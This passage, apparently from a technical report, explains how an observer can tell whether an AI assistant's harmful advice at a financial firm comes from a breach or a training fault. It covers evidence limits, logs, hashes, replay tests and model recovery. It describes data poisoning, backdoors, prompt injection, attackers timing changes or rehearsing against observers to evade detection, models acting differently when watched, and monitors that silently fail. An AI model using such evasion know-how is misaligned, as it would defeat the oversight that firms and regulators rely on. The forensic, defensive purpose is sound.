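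Ideally, the observer would estimate the chance of a breach by taking a large number of past cases in which an assistant began to steer clients and counting how many turned out to be breaches. Published cases aren't a fair sample, though, because companies choose which incidents to explain and some successful attacks may never be recognised. Past frequencies can also go out of date, because attackers turn to whatever has become easy or profitable.

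Conditions at a particular firm can also help identify the cause. *Bayesian network model to distinguish between intentional attacks and accidental technical failures* (Chockalingam, Pieters and colleagues, 2021) uses them in a case involving floodgates. Its Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached, is meant to help operators decide whether a sensor problem comes from an attack or a technical failure. The conditions it includes are easy physical access to the sensor, a Wi-Fi connection, a lack of firmware updates and poor maintenance. Some factors and test results in the network make an attack more likely, and others make a sensor failure more likely.

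The financial firm could draw up a similar list, covering how many people can edit the system prompt, whether outsiders can add to the retrieval store, and how thoroughly the supplier tests new versions of the model. If all staff can edit the prompt, the prior for an unauthorised change should be higher than at a firm where two people must approve each edit. The exact number would still be a judgement, but the firm and its supplier could agree on it before any incident, when neither knows which answer will suit them.

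An observer can also report the likelihood ratio and leave the prior to the reader. The suspicious timing and the failed check have a combined ratio of 2,400, so anyone who put the probability of a breach at 0.8% or more beforehand should now be at least 95% sure of it. The timing alone has a ratio of 8, which makes a breach the more likely cause only for someone who started above 11.1%. Reporting the ratio is probably best when several parties will dispute the finding, because they can see whether they disagree about the evidence or about the prior.

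### The best possible accuracy

Even an observer that reasons perfectly can't be more accurate than its evidence allows. If a breach and a training fault are equally likely beforehand, the observer's best strategy is to name the cause under which the investigation's outcome is more probable.

Let p be the probability of an outcome under a breach and q its probability under a training fault. Since each cause has a prior of one half, the chance of reaching that outcome and naming the right cause is half of whichever is larger, p or q. The larger of two numbers is equal to their average plus half the difference between them. Over all the outcomes, the averages add up to 1, because the p values add up to 1 and so do the q values. This leaves

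best accuracy = ½ + ½ × total variation distance

where the total variation distance is half the sum of the differences between p and q, ignoring their signs. In plain words, it is the largest gap between the two causes in the probability of any result, or of any group of results. A distance of 0 means that both causes produce the same evidence equally often, so the observer might as well toss a coin. A distance of 1 means that no outcome is possible under both, so the observer can always be right. At a distance of 0.1, the best possible accuracy is 55%.

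In the firm's case, the suspicious timing has a probability of 0.8 under one cause and 0.1 under the other, so the distance is 0.7 and the best accuracy is 85%. For the integrity check, the distance is only 0.299 and the best accuracy is 65%. Although a failed check is very convincing, the weights usually pass, and the observer learns little from a pass. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the cause, using both gives a distance of about 0.76 and an accuracy of 88%.

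Accuracy is misleading when one cause is rare. With a 5% prior probability of a breach, an observer that always answered "training fault" would be right 95% of the time. One that used both pieces of evidence and named the likelier cause would be right 96.4% of the time, but would catch only the 30% of breaches in which the weights fail the check. A buyer should therefore also ask what share of breaches an observer misses.

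More computing power can bring an observer closer to the limit but can't take it beyond. The derivation already assumes that the observer knows every probability and uses all its evidence perfectly. The extra rounds in Raj and colleagues' test helped on long records, where there was still overlooked evidence to find. Once an observer has used everything in the record, thinking for longer won't help. (It may also fall well short of the limit, since there are proofs that no feasible test can find some planted backdoors.)

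New kinds of evidence can raise the limit itself. In the earlier example of the false web page, the data and the weights can't show whether the author meant to poison a model. The distance on that evidence is 0, so an observer of any size would be guessing. A message in which the author discusses the plan could settle the question. Access has the same effect in the case that Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe. They rate confidence as high for the supplier, which can examine the weights and training data, medium for the firm, which has the logs and documents, and low for the regulator. A right to see the supplier's records might raise the regulator's confidence to the supplier's level, but faster computers wouldn't.

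More evidence of the same kind helps only if it is independent. If a clue points to the right cause 55% of the time, a majority vote of 101 such independent clues would be right about 84% of the time. But 101 conversations with the same assistant, all of which include the same false document, are closer to one clue repeated 101 times.

Attackers can also lower the limit. Once they learn that observers look for unscheduled changes, they can time their own changes to coincide with scheduled ones. If the share of breaches with suspicious timing fell from 80% to 20%, the distance would fall from 0.7 to 0.1 and the best accuracy from 85% to 55%. An observer that kept using the old figures would be overconfident and would tend to clear the most careful attackers.

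### The argument that nobody can monitor advanced AI

Better evidence can relax the limits described so far. In *Unmonitorability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2023) argues that a more absolute limit exists. He defines monitorability as the ability to predict accurately, for any input, which advanced capabilities a system might display. He argues that nobody can do this reliably for advanced AI before the capabilities appear, even with an AI as the monitor.

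He gives many reasons. New capabilities can emerge abruptly and stay hidden until someone happens to supply the right input. AI systems are too complex for people to understand fully, and they can act faster than people can react. A system that recognises it is being watched may behave differently, as Volkswagen's engines did when they reduced emissions only during tests. An attacker may also have planted a backdoor that nobody can find.

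Hidden capabilities and human reaction times are mainly obstacles to prediction, because a diagnosis starts from behaviour that has already appeared and the observer can spend weeks on it. The other obstacles still matter after the harm, because a model can be just as hard to understand in hindsight, and one that behaves differently under test can mislead an active observer. Even then, diagnosis has an advantage over prediction because there can be a record to examine. Yampolskiy suggests keeping a full log of a system's history as one remedy, and he quotes a proposal to go back over a reproducible record with better tools and look for deception that began months earlier.

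He also relies on a mathematical result. In *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021) prove that an observer who can read a robot's program and watch it work cannot always tell whether it will always obey a given set of rules, as long as a robot could either keep or break those rules.

The proof for robots with unlimited memory uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no general method can tell, for every computer program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. A robot could behave perfectly while running another program in the background, a hundred steps at a time, and switch to misbehaving if that program ever finishes. This robot will always behave well if and only if the background program never finishes. A method that could determine, for every robot, whether it will always behave well would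 therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

For robots with limited memory, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann use a different construction. They suppose that an observer has a checker that can always tell whether the message one robot is about to send another obeys the rules. They then design a robot that has access to the same checker. When this robot meets another with the same program, it uses the checker to predict whether a robot of that kind would send a message that obeys the rules. It then does the opposite, so the checker is wrong whichever result it gives.

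Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022) extend the result in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*. They treat a robot's behaviour as an endless stream of interactions and argue that interactive testing in a finite time can't settle the matter either.

These results are sound, but they rule out only a method that works for every possible program, and an observer at the financial firm has to deal with one assistant. A method can fail on a robot built to defeat it and still work on most of the systems people use. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann suggest limiting which programs are allowed as one way around the problem.

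The word "always" matters even more. Nobody may be able to tell whether the robot's background program will ever finish, but anyone with a copy can run it and find out whether it finished before last Tuesday. A past incident likewise involves a finite number of conversations, documents and settings, so an investigator with the weights, the inputs and a record of the model's random choices could in principle replay it. In practice some of those records are often missing, but that is a gap in the evidence, not a mathematical impossibility.

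The robot that does the opposite also depends on special conditions. The checker must answer yes or no before the robot acts, and it doesn't use historical data. An observer investigating last month's steering can use the history and return a verdict of "undetermined", and the assistant can't change what it did after hearing the verdict. An attacker with a copy of the observer could still rehearse an attack, changing it until the observer mistook it for a training fault, so the firm should keep the observer away from anyone who might want to practise on it.

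Solving the halting problem wouldn't complete the diagnosis, because perfectly predicting what a program will do wouldn't show whether an employee had permission to change a prompt.

After deleting a false document or restoring an earlier model, the firm will want to know whether the assistant is now safe, and the theorems do apply to that question. The observer can report that the cause it found is gone and that the steering didn't recur in its tests, but it has no general method for establishing that the assistant will never steer clients again.

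## Passive observers and the records they need

A passive observer can't question the assistant, so it depends on records that someone else chose to keep. The assistant's answers are the easiest to obtain, but they usually reveal little about what caused a fault. Shukla, Parada and Pearlson, in *Trusting the Needle in the Haystack*, interviewed 20 people, mostly managers, developers and security specialists, at 15 organisations about protecting machine learning systems. A recurring theme was that managers may be unable to tell a valid output from a hacked one. Firms use these systems to find unexpected patterns, so a surprising result isn't in itself a sign of trouble. One interviewee was studying how an operator could know whether a system was "just acting up" or under attack. The researchers added that careless data handling can look like manipulation, so an operational fault can be mistaken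 for a breach.

The interviews show what these people found difficult but don't measure how often they would guess wrong. *Cybersecurity Management of AI Systems* (Shukla, Parada and Pearlson, 2021) reported them in May of that year, before today's assistants. Assistants now write fluently on almost any subject, which has probably made a tampered answer harder to spot.

### What each record can show

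Seven kinds of record are useful in the financial case. The more a record's contents would differ between a breach and a training fault, the more useful it is.

| Record | What a breach would tend to leave | What a training fault would tend to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Access logs | A login, upload or edit by someone without permission | The usual staff doing their usual work |
| Hashes (digital fingerprints) of the weights | A mismatch with the approved copy, if the attacker changed the weights | A match |
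| History of system prompts and settings | An edit that nobody approved | No edit that could explain the advice |
| Retrieval store | A false document, added before the steering began | Accurate documents that don't favour the product |
| Full inputs | Hidden instructions, or one odd phrase in many of the harmful conversations | Ordinary questions that lead to bad advice |
| Tool calls | Transactions that benefit one outsider | Mistakes with no consistent beneficiary |
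| Time of onset | A start soon after an unapproved change | A start at launch or with a new model version |

Access logs and approval records are the main evidence on whether someone had authority, while the other records mostly help to locate the cause. But an access log shows an intruder with a stolen password as the employee who owns it, and an attacker who poisons a public web page never logs in. The firm's logs also don't record who handled the supplier's training data.

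A prompt history has to contain the text the model received. In July 2025, the published history of Grok's prompts lacked the line that xAI later blamed, because other code had added it. The retrieval store needs a history too, since an attacker may delete a false document after it has had its effect. Ideally, the firm would also log which passages the retriever returned for each answer. If the suspicious product sheet was absent from most of the harmful conversations, it can't have directly caused the advice in those conversations.

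Full inputs include every email, document and web page the model read, as well as the client's question. A log that keeps only the question will omit a prompt injection in an email, and the harmful answer will look like the model's own mistake. Tool calls help distinguish the bad advice from the unauthorised transaction, because they show what the assistant tried to do and whether a policy check ran.

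Knowing when the steering began narrows the search to whatever changed just before, but the date is often hard to establish. Suppose the steering affects 1 conversation in 500 and the firm has 100 conversations a day. The chance of no cases in ten days is then about 13.5%, and the firm may have changed several other things in that time. A backdoor can also stay inactive for months until its trigger appears, so the change that planted it may have been made long before the steering began.

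### How a hash comparison works

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size, even hundreds of gigabytes of weights, into a short string of characters called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64-character hashes. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as the first.

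The supplier computes a hash of the approved weights and stores it where an attacker with access to the weights can't reach it. The stored copy of those weights is a known-good version, meaning that somebody has verified its integrity. Later, the supplier or the observer hashes the weights in use and compares the two hashes. If they match, the files are identical for all practical purposes.

A hash match can't reveal poisoning that happened before the supplier took the first hash. Hashing the training data when it is collected would also expose later tampering, but a page that an attacker poisoned before the supplier copied it will still match.

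A hash mismatch doesn't show what changed or who changed it. Converting the weights to a more compact format changes the hash completely, even if the model behaves almost exactly as before. To learn more, someone has to compare the two sets of weights number by number and look for an approval record. Checking the file on disk can also miss a change to the copy in the computer's memory, which produces the answers.

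Somebody also has to make sure that the check works. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes an AI agent system that only ever ran its integrity checker in the mode that resets the baseline, so the checker never compared anything. If the system's knowledge base had been emptied, the checker would have accepted the empty version as its new baseline and reported it intact the next morning. Another checker returned "ok" even after the entire log it was meant to verify had been deleted. The simplest precaution is to alter a spare copy and see whether the check detects the change.

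### Tracing a fall in performance to changes in the data

The assistant can get worse even when every component matches its known-good version, because the questions it receives, or the right answers to them, may have changed. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) developed a method for estimating how much each such change contributed to a fall in performance. They designed it for models that make predictions, such as whether a patient will die, but a small invented example from the financial firm shows how it works.

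Last year, 80% of clients' questions were simple and 20% were complex. The assistant got 5% of the simple ones and 10% of the complex ones wrong, an overall error rate of 6%. This year half the questions are complex. New tax rules have also made some of its old answers wrong, so its error rate on complex questions is now 30%. Its overall error rate has risen by 11.5 percentage points, to 17.5%.

The first step is to work out the error rate for every combination of old and new conditions:

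| Mix of questions | Tax rules | Error rate | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 6% | 0 |
| New | Old | 7.5% | 1.5 |
| Old | New | 10% | 4 |
| New | New | 17.5% | 11.5 |

On their own, the new mix adds 1.5 points and the new rules add 4. The other 6 of the 11.5 points arise because the new rules do more damage when more questions are complex. To divide those 6 points between the two changes, Zhang and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. Each change's total share is the average of what it adds over every possible order of making the changes.

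If the mix changes first, it adds 1.5 points to the error rate. If it changes second, it raises the rate from 10% to 17.5%, adding 7.5 points. Its share is the average of the two, 4.5 points. The rules add 4 points if they change first and 10 if they change second, so their share is 7. The shares add up to the total increase of 11.5 points, as they always do under this method. The number of combinations grows quickly with more changes, reaching 1,024 for ten, so the researchers use approximations for larger sets.

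The method reweights old records to estimate the error rate for a year with the new mix of questions and the old rules, which nobody has observed. Out of 100 old questions, 80 were simple, with 4 errors, and 20 were complex, with 2 errors. The new mix is half simple and half complex, so each simple question counts as 50/80, or 0.625, and each complex one as 50/20, or 2.5. The weighted total is 4 × 0.625 + 2 × 2.5 = 7.5 errors per 100 questions. When the data have many variables, Zhang and colleagues train classifiers to tell old records from new ones and calculate the weights from the classifiers' output.

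In one of their tests, the researchers trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care using data from hospitals in the American Midwest, then tested it on hospitals in the South. They had removed many older patients from the training data, so they knew that age should matter. The method attributed 29.5% of the fall in performance to age. When they added more older patients to the training data, the fall shrank by 36.6%.

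The method has two requirements that limit its use against attackers. First, every kind of case in the new data must also occur in the old data, or there is nothing to reweight. A new kind of hidden instruction has no counterpart in the old data. Second, the analyst must already know which variables influence which others. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which two different mechanisms produce exactly the same fall in performance, and they note that data alone generally can't identify the right one.

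The shares are also easy to misread as what the firm would gain from undoing each change. Restoring the old mix would lower the error rate by 7.5 points, and restoring the old rules would lower it by 10. Those figures add up to more than 11.5 because undoing either change would remove the same 6 points. The Shapley value divides those points equally, but this is only a reasonable convention.

Later work has relaxed some of these requirements. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, test whether any sizeable group has suffered a large fall in performance, and then which variables could explain it, without needing a complete map of causes. This would suit an observer whose assistant misleads only some clients, since an average over all clients can hide the problem. Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2026), in *ShapShift*, explain changes in a model's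 predictions rather than in its accuracy, so they don't need the right answers. They also report how much of the change their explanation leaves out. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) applies the Shapley approach to medical images.

These methods locate a change in the data, but they don't identify who made it. In the firm's case, more complex questions might come from an advertising campaign aimed at wealthier clients or from an attacker who floods the assistant with them. The apparent change in the right answers might come from a new law or from someone tampering with the answer key the firm uses for scoring. The cause may also be operational. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) gives the example of a failed data-processing job that fills a column with empty values, which also looks like a shift in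 the data.

Alarms for such shifts are poor evidence of an attack. *Online AutoML* (2026) describes a small experiment with models that learn continuously from data about networks of connected devices. The researchers poisoned the data by swapping labels or adding noise, and ran a detector for drift in the models' behaviour. In the noise trials, one model set off 13 alarms with no poisoning and 13 at the highest rate of poisoning. Another set off none without poisoning, 24 at a middle rate and none at the highest. Only one of those 24 alarms coincided with a poisoned example, and in the label-swapping trials no alarm did. The researchers also warn against treating drift as proof of poisoning. They didn't compare repeated runs or test for statistical significance, so the exact counts may not mean much.

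An attack can also leave the inputs looking normal. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), fraudsters who imitate legitimate customers can defeat a fraud model without changing the overall pattern of transactions. An observer that finds no shift in the inputs therefore can't rule out an attack.

### Who can reach the records, and for how long

Dehghantanha and Homayoun sort investigations by what the investigator can access. White-box access covers the weights, the training data and the records of how the developer made the model. Grey-box access covers the deployment's logs, prompts, settings and retrieval store, but not the weights or training data. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. In practice, access doesn't always fit these categories. An investigator may have the weights without the training data, or logs without the system prompt.

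They also rank the evidence by how quickly it disappears, adapting an older rule for investigating ordinary computers:

| Evidence, most short-lived first | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Working memory of the AI chips | New data may overwrite it within a single request |
| The full text that the model read | It usually vanishes with the request unless the software saves it |
| Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Only a recording made at the time can capture them |
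| Memory of the host computer | Investigators can recover some of it, but tools for AI software are immature |
| Logs of requests and responses | They usually survive if logging was on |
| Retrieval store | It changes whenever someone adds or removes a document |
| Saved tool calls and the agent's memory | They survive if the software records them |
| Weights | They are stable, but usually only the developer has them |
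| Training data and its history | They are the most stable, and usually stay with the developer |

They advise collecting the most short-lived evidence within reach first, even if longer-lasting evidence would be more informative. A standing observer can save the full text of each request before it disappears.

The last two rows show why the party first harmed often can't find the cause. The firm notices the steering and holds the logs, but the best evidence of poisoned training is in the training data, which the supplier holds. A defrauded client may have only a transcript. The longest-lasting evidence is therefore often unavailable to those who need it most, and the records they can access may be gone before they know they need them.

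The three verdicts in the running case differ in confidence because the supplier has white-box access (high confidence), the firm has grey-box access (medium) and the regulator has black-box access (low). The supplier links the steering to poisoned fine-tuning examples using training-data attribution, which estimates how much particular training examples influenced an output.

The firm also finds that the policy checks ran as configured. If they did and an unauthorised transaction still went through, the configuration was probably too permissive, and nobody needed to tamper with the checks. The transaction would then be partly an operational fault, whatever caused the advice.

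The three grades come from an invented case, and nobody measured how often investigators with each kind of access are right. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their procedure a "first scaffold, not a validated standard" and say it still needs testing on real investigations. They also warn that white-box techniques such as training-data attribution are often approximate in large models. Even the supplier's high-confidence verdict needs support from other evidence, such as a record of how the poisoned examples got into the data.

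The regulator may also be testing a version of the model that never gave the bad advice, because the supplier has updated the model since then. To deal with this, Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped link between a piece of behaviour and the model version, settings, retrieval store and serving conditions that produced it. For instance, the supplier might attach to each answer a signed receipt with hashes of the weights and the system prompt. The firm could then check whether the steering began with a new version, and the regulator could ask for the version named on the receipt.

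Attestation has to cover more than the weights. In August 2025, Anthropic's systems sent requests to the wrong servers, and a receipt that identified only the model would not have revealed the error. An accurate receipt for a poisoned model would also be valid, because it would show only which model gave the advice, not whether anyone had tampered with its training. A dishonest supplier might sign a false receipt, so someone else would need a way to check that the receipts are true.

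### An observer in daily use

Wu reports on an observer deployed in a real agent system that he designed and operates. It watches for what he calls fail-plausible failures, in which the system turns an internal error into fluent, false content. In one earlier incident, the system had turned captured error pages into an analysis of a nonexistent "platform crisis". The observer doesn't try to tell a breach from a training fault, so its results provide little evidence about diagnosis and are more useful for showing how an observer itself can go wrong.

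The observer reads the system's output once a day and changes nothing. It applies five fixed rules to detect warning signs, such as error codes in text meant for the user or confident claims that rest on weak sources. If a rule fires, a language model examines the text and must support any accusation with an exact quotation. The software discards quotations that it can't find in the text, and if none remain it drops the language model's accusation.

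Wu labelled 24 past incidents and judged that such an observer could fully detect 3 of them and partly detect 5. The other 16 left nothing in the content for it to find. He then tested the fixed rules on a small set of examples. They caught all 6 known failures, raised no false alarms on 4 sound texts, and missed all 4 failures of kinds he had written no rule for. The 6 successes are unsurprising, because he derived the rules from past incidents like these. The result on the sound texts is also weak evidence, because rules that wrongly flagged half of all sound texts would still have about a 6% chance of passing 4 in a row.

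Wu pre-registered the live trial, meaning he fixed the criteria and the method of analysis before looking at the results. The observer first ran in shadow mode, where its verdicts couldn't affect scores or send alerts. On its first run, it raised a false alarm over star ratings that repeated for legitimate reasons. After he corrected the rule, 26 days passed without a verdict, which met his criteria for letting its verdicts take effect. It also issued none in the next 12 recorded days. Under his rules, he couldn't report this as perfect precision, because precision is the share of accusations that are correct and is undefined when there are none. As he says, the live trial can't show whether the observer had nothing to catch or was unable to catch anything.

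Meanwhile, the observer had produced ten silent failures of its own. In one, it read the first 2,000 characters of a sound document, saw that its extract ended in the middle of a word, and reported that the document was cut short. It also twice accused a working list that was supposed to stop the system from analysing the same link again. The first accusation relied on dates from before the list existed, and the second presented a bug that someone had already fixed as an ongoing failure. (Between the two, it had correctly caught that bug.)

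Several failures made the observer's own records unreliable. For about two months, its automated tests wrote invented failures into its real history. The switch meant to put its verdicts into effect wasn't connected, and once it was, the verdicts arrived too late to change any scores, although the reports indicated that they had. The observer could also record a day as successful when it had failed to write its report. At the financial firm, false entries like those from the tests could make the steering appear to start at a different time and lead the observer to attribute it to the wrong change.

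The observer's ordinary operation didn't catch any of the ten failures. People found them by reading its reports sceptically, auditing its code and checking that the switch worked before using it, although in one case a remark in the observer's own output gave the first clue. Wu and an AI model, Claude, built the observer and prepared the account of it together, but the account is still fairly credible about these failures because its author had little reason to exaggerate them. It covers only one system, so the count of ten doesn't show how often other observers would fail.

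The rule about exact quotations would be worth copying in an observer that accuses people of breaches, because anyone could look up the log entry it cites. But the rule wouldn't have prevented the accusation about the shortened document, because the words at the end of the extract were in the document. The mistake was to assume that nothing came after them. Wu's remedy was to tell the language model when it is seeing only part of a text. An observer of the financial assistant would also need to be told when its logs are incomplete, since a conversation with the email missing can look just like one in which no email arrived.

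## Active observers and the tests they run

If a false product sheet and a new version of the model reach the financial firm on the same day, an active observer can separate their effects by removing the sheet, leaving the new model in place, and checking whether the assistant still steers clients.

Reading the logs is sometimes enough to narrow the search. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes an application that researched a question and produced a report containing false information. The analyst considered three explanations: the model had made something up, someone had manipulated the web pages it read, or someone had poisoned the application's own document collection. The log listed the research plan, the links visited and the requests sent to the model, and the analyst ruled out the first two explanations on this basis. But the log didn't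 show which part of the program had let the poisoned content in, and 1,518 candidates remained. A list of links and requests also seems like weak evidence that the model hadn't made something up. Running the question again without the suspect document would have tested the analyst's conclusion directly.

Someone reading a log can also blame the wrong step. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a customer support agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The third step moves the money, but the agent made the decision in the second. Shah cites a benchmark on which the best AI judges picked the decisive step from a transcript only about 14% of the time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*,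 argue that a judge who only reads a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause from something that happened alongside it. They say that anyone who blames an agent's history for a failure should change that history and run the agent again.

### Replaying an incident

To run such a test on the financial assistant, the observer saves the state of the whole system and replays the recorded inputs on a copy. It then replaces one component with a known-good version, repeats each run many times, and compares how often the harm occurs with and without the replacement.

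Saving the state is hard because it is easy to leave out something that affects what happens next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states from the middle of tasks in a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each state and compared what happened next with the original run. A fixed program chose the actions instead of a language model, so a perfect copy should have behaved identically. Yet the restored runs differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files were byte-for-byte identical, but they left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool would fail next. When they saved that position as well, all 24 restored runs matched the originals.

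The faulty copies agreed with one another in every state, so an observer that checked them only against each other would have trusted them. Their differences from the original never changed the final result of a task, and the experiment doesn't show how much they would affect a language model's decisions. Still, the observer should always include a control, a replay in which it changes nothing, and compare it with the original record. If the assistant steered 30% of clients in the record but steers only 5% in the control, the copy is missing something important.

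For this comparison, the observer should replay all the conversations from a given period, not just the harmful ones. Some of the harmful conversations went badly by chance, so they would look better on a second run even if nobody had fixed anything.

Language models add randomness of their own. Developers can set a model's "temperature" to 0, which makes it always pick the most probable next token. Even then, as Shah explains, a model on shared servers may give different answers to the same input, because the chips round their arithmetic differently depending on how many requests they handle together. A model running alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed gave identical output each time. A firm that rents its model usually can't arrange this, so it has to compare rates across repeated runs.

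The observer should also keep everything before the replacement fixed. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), which uses replay to improve how agents manage their context, points out that full reruns use a lot of resources and are hard to interpret, because later steps may diverge for unrelated reasons. Its method keeps the earlier steps and edits only what the model sees at one decision. At the financial firm, the observer could replay a conversation up to the point where the assistant retrieves the product sheet, then continue it with and without the sheet.

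A single successful rerun is weak evidence that a particular step caused a failure. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step in a failed run, repeats everything after it, and counts the step as responsible if at least one of several replacements turns the failure into a success. This rule would be too lenient for an assistant whose answers vary. If harm occurs in 30% of runs, three reruns with no change will include at least one harmless run 97% of the time, so almost any step could seem responsible.

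Shah deals with a related problem. Rerunning an agent from an early step also gives every later decision another chance to turn out well, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. He therefore blames the latest step at which redoing the decision still changes the outcome. This rule found the right step in a small artificial example with a known answer, which is encouraging but is little evidence that it would work on long, messy incidents.

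### A two-by-two example

Suppose the access logs show that an outsider added the false product sheet without permission. The supplier suspects that the model was also too ready to believe what it retrieved, and retrains it to check product claims more carefully. The observer replays the same clients' questions with every combination of weights and store, and counts the share of runs that end in harmful advice (the figures are invented):

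| | Tampered store | Clean store |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 30% | 1% |
| Retrained weights | 2% | 1% |

Cleaning the store while keeping the original weights cuts the rate from 30% to 1%, so nearly all the harm required the tampering. Retraining the model while leaving the store tampered cuts the rate to 2%, so nearly all the harm also required the weak training. The right verdict is therefore a breach combined with a training fault.

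Someone who tried only one replacement would have found half of this answer and probably stopped. The supplier could use correct figures from the top row to blame the intruder, and the firm could use correct figures from the left column to blame the supplier.

The bottom right cell shows the harm that remains when neither cause is present, which is 1%. Tampering alone adds one percentage point and weak training alone adds nothing, but together they add 29. If the observer wanted to divide those 29 points between the two causes, the Shapley value would assign 15 to tampering and 14 to weak training. Shah uses the same method for failures that need two bad steps. In his artificial example, the two necessary steps received 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step received about zero.

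Other results would have changed the verdict. If the retrained model had still done harm in 29% of runs with the tampered store, the evidence would have pointed to the breach alone. If the original model had done harm in 30% of runs with either store, and the retrained model in 1% with either, the false sheet would have been a coincidence and the cause would have been in the weights.

The firm can replace the store with a copy from before the sheet arrived. But if the weights always had this weakness, no earlier good version exists, and retraining changes many things at once. A retrained model that refused to recommend any product would score well in the table but be useless to clients, so the observer should check that the model still answers ordinary questions properly. The observer should also try false sheets with different wording, in case the model has only learned to reject this one.

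The table also doesn't show who caused either problem. Data poisoning might have caused the weakness in the weights, in which case both causes would be breaches.

Filling in the table may also require the firm and the supplier to cooperate, because the firm controls the store and the supplier controls the weights. In the case described by Dehghantanha and Homayoun, the firm tested the suspicious entry by itself, which is like seeing only the 2% cell of the table. An observer with access to both the store and the weights could test all four combinations.

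### How many runs are enough

Three runs of each version would be far too few. Even if a version gives harmful answers 30% of the time, there is a 34% chance that three runs will show none. With 30 runs of each, the observer would expect about nine harmful answers from the original system and one or none after a replacement. If the two versions were equally harmful, a split as uneven as nine to one would occur only about 1% of the time.

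A hundred runs of each would be enough for most purposes. If 30 of the first hundred and 2 of the second were harmful, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 22% to 40% and 0.6% to 7%, which are far apart. The whole table would take 400 runs.

The observer needs many more runs to detect small differences. It would need around 2,300 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 2% from one of 1% at the usual 5% significance threshold. With only 100 runs of each, it shouldn't claim that the tampered store doubles the harm done by the retrained model, but it can say that any remaining effect is small compared with the original 30%.

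These calculations assume that the runs are a fair sample of the conversations that matter. A hundred replays of one client's conversation measure the rate only for that conversation, so it is better to spread the runs over many clients and questions.

Testing many components also raises the risk of a false positive. If an observer tests 20 harmless components and each has a 5% chance of seeming to matter, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The observer should therefore repeat any positive result with fresh runs. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical as the list of suspects grows, since five suspects already give 32 combinations, or 3,200 runs at a hundred each. The passive records can help by shortening the list before the tests begin.

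### Recovering the model that was running

All these tests assume that the observer has the model that caused the harm. The supplier's stored copy may differ from it, especially if the model keeps learning after release. In *AI Psychiatry*, Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024) describe a self-driving car that misreads a traffic sign and crashes. The manufacturer has the original model, but the one in the car has since changed.

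The AiP tool starts from a memory image, which is a copy of everything in a computer's working memory at one moment. Main memory holds a description of the model, including its layers and the size of each block of weights. The graphics chip's memory usually holds the weights themselves, as long runs of unlabeled numbers. AiP finds the description, follows the memory addresses in it to the weights, and discards what remains of blocks the program no longer uses. It then rebuilds the model on the investigator's own machine.

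The researchers tested AiP on five kinds of model, each in six versions of the underlying software. It recovered every weight in all 30 cases, and the rebuilt models were exactly as accurate as the originals. Recovery took from just over a minute to almost six hours. Investigators could then scan the recovered weights for backdoors, which worked much better in the tests than probing the model from outside.

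In another experiment, the researchers took memory images of two models every five minutes during training and introduced poisoned data partway through. The success rate of the planted attack rose from almost nothing to about 98% in one model and 100% in the other, and stayed there after the data became clean again, while overall accuracy barely changed. A series of such images could therefore help date a poisoning that ordinary performance figures would miss, although the researchers already knew which trigger to test.

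Weights alone may not be enough to run a model, because companies often modify the program code that uses them. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026) presents ZEN, a tool that recovers this code as well. ZEN combines the weights and code into a fingerprint and finds the closest match in a library of known base models. It then works out what the company changed and applies the same changes to a fresh copy of the base model.

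ZEN identified the right base model for all 21 systems in the test, 14 of them customised, and got each one running. Performance matched the original, apart from tiny differences in one family of models. In the most heavily customised system, 83.3% of the model's functions differed from the base. By comparison, exporting the recovered weights in a standard format produced a working model for only one of the 14 customised systems. Because the library of seven candidates always contained the right base model, the test does not show how ZEN would handle a model built from scratch.

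The largest model that AiP recovered had 94.6 million weights. ZEN's largest was Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion weights, which ran on a single graphics chip. Today's largest language models can have hundreds of billions of weights or more, spread over many chips, and neither study tested a model split across chips. ZEN works only with systems written in Python. Both tools need a complete memory image, and encrypted or protected memory can prevent them from getting one.

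Access is probably a bigger obstacle than size. Someone investigating a car crash may have the car's computer in front of them, but the financial firm's model runs on servers that belong to the supplier or a cloud company, so an observer would need the owner's permission to copy the memory. A cooperative supplier could provide the weights instead, though a memory image would still be useful for checking that they were the right ones.

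### Observers that stop harm

Some active observers intervene during an incident instead of testing a copy afterwards. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025) tested such "guardian agents". They built five simulated systems in which several AI agents worked together, for example to plan a trip or write software. They secretly instructed one agent to manipulate the others into a harmful action, such as buying something without the user's permission. A guardian agent read the messages between the agents and ended the episode if it judged that an agent was acting adversarially.

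The researchers had 238 harmful actions to try, and each agent took a turn as the adversary. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of the adversaries got the action carried out. The last column in the table follows from the other two:

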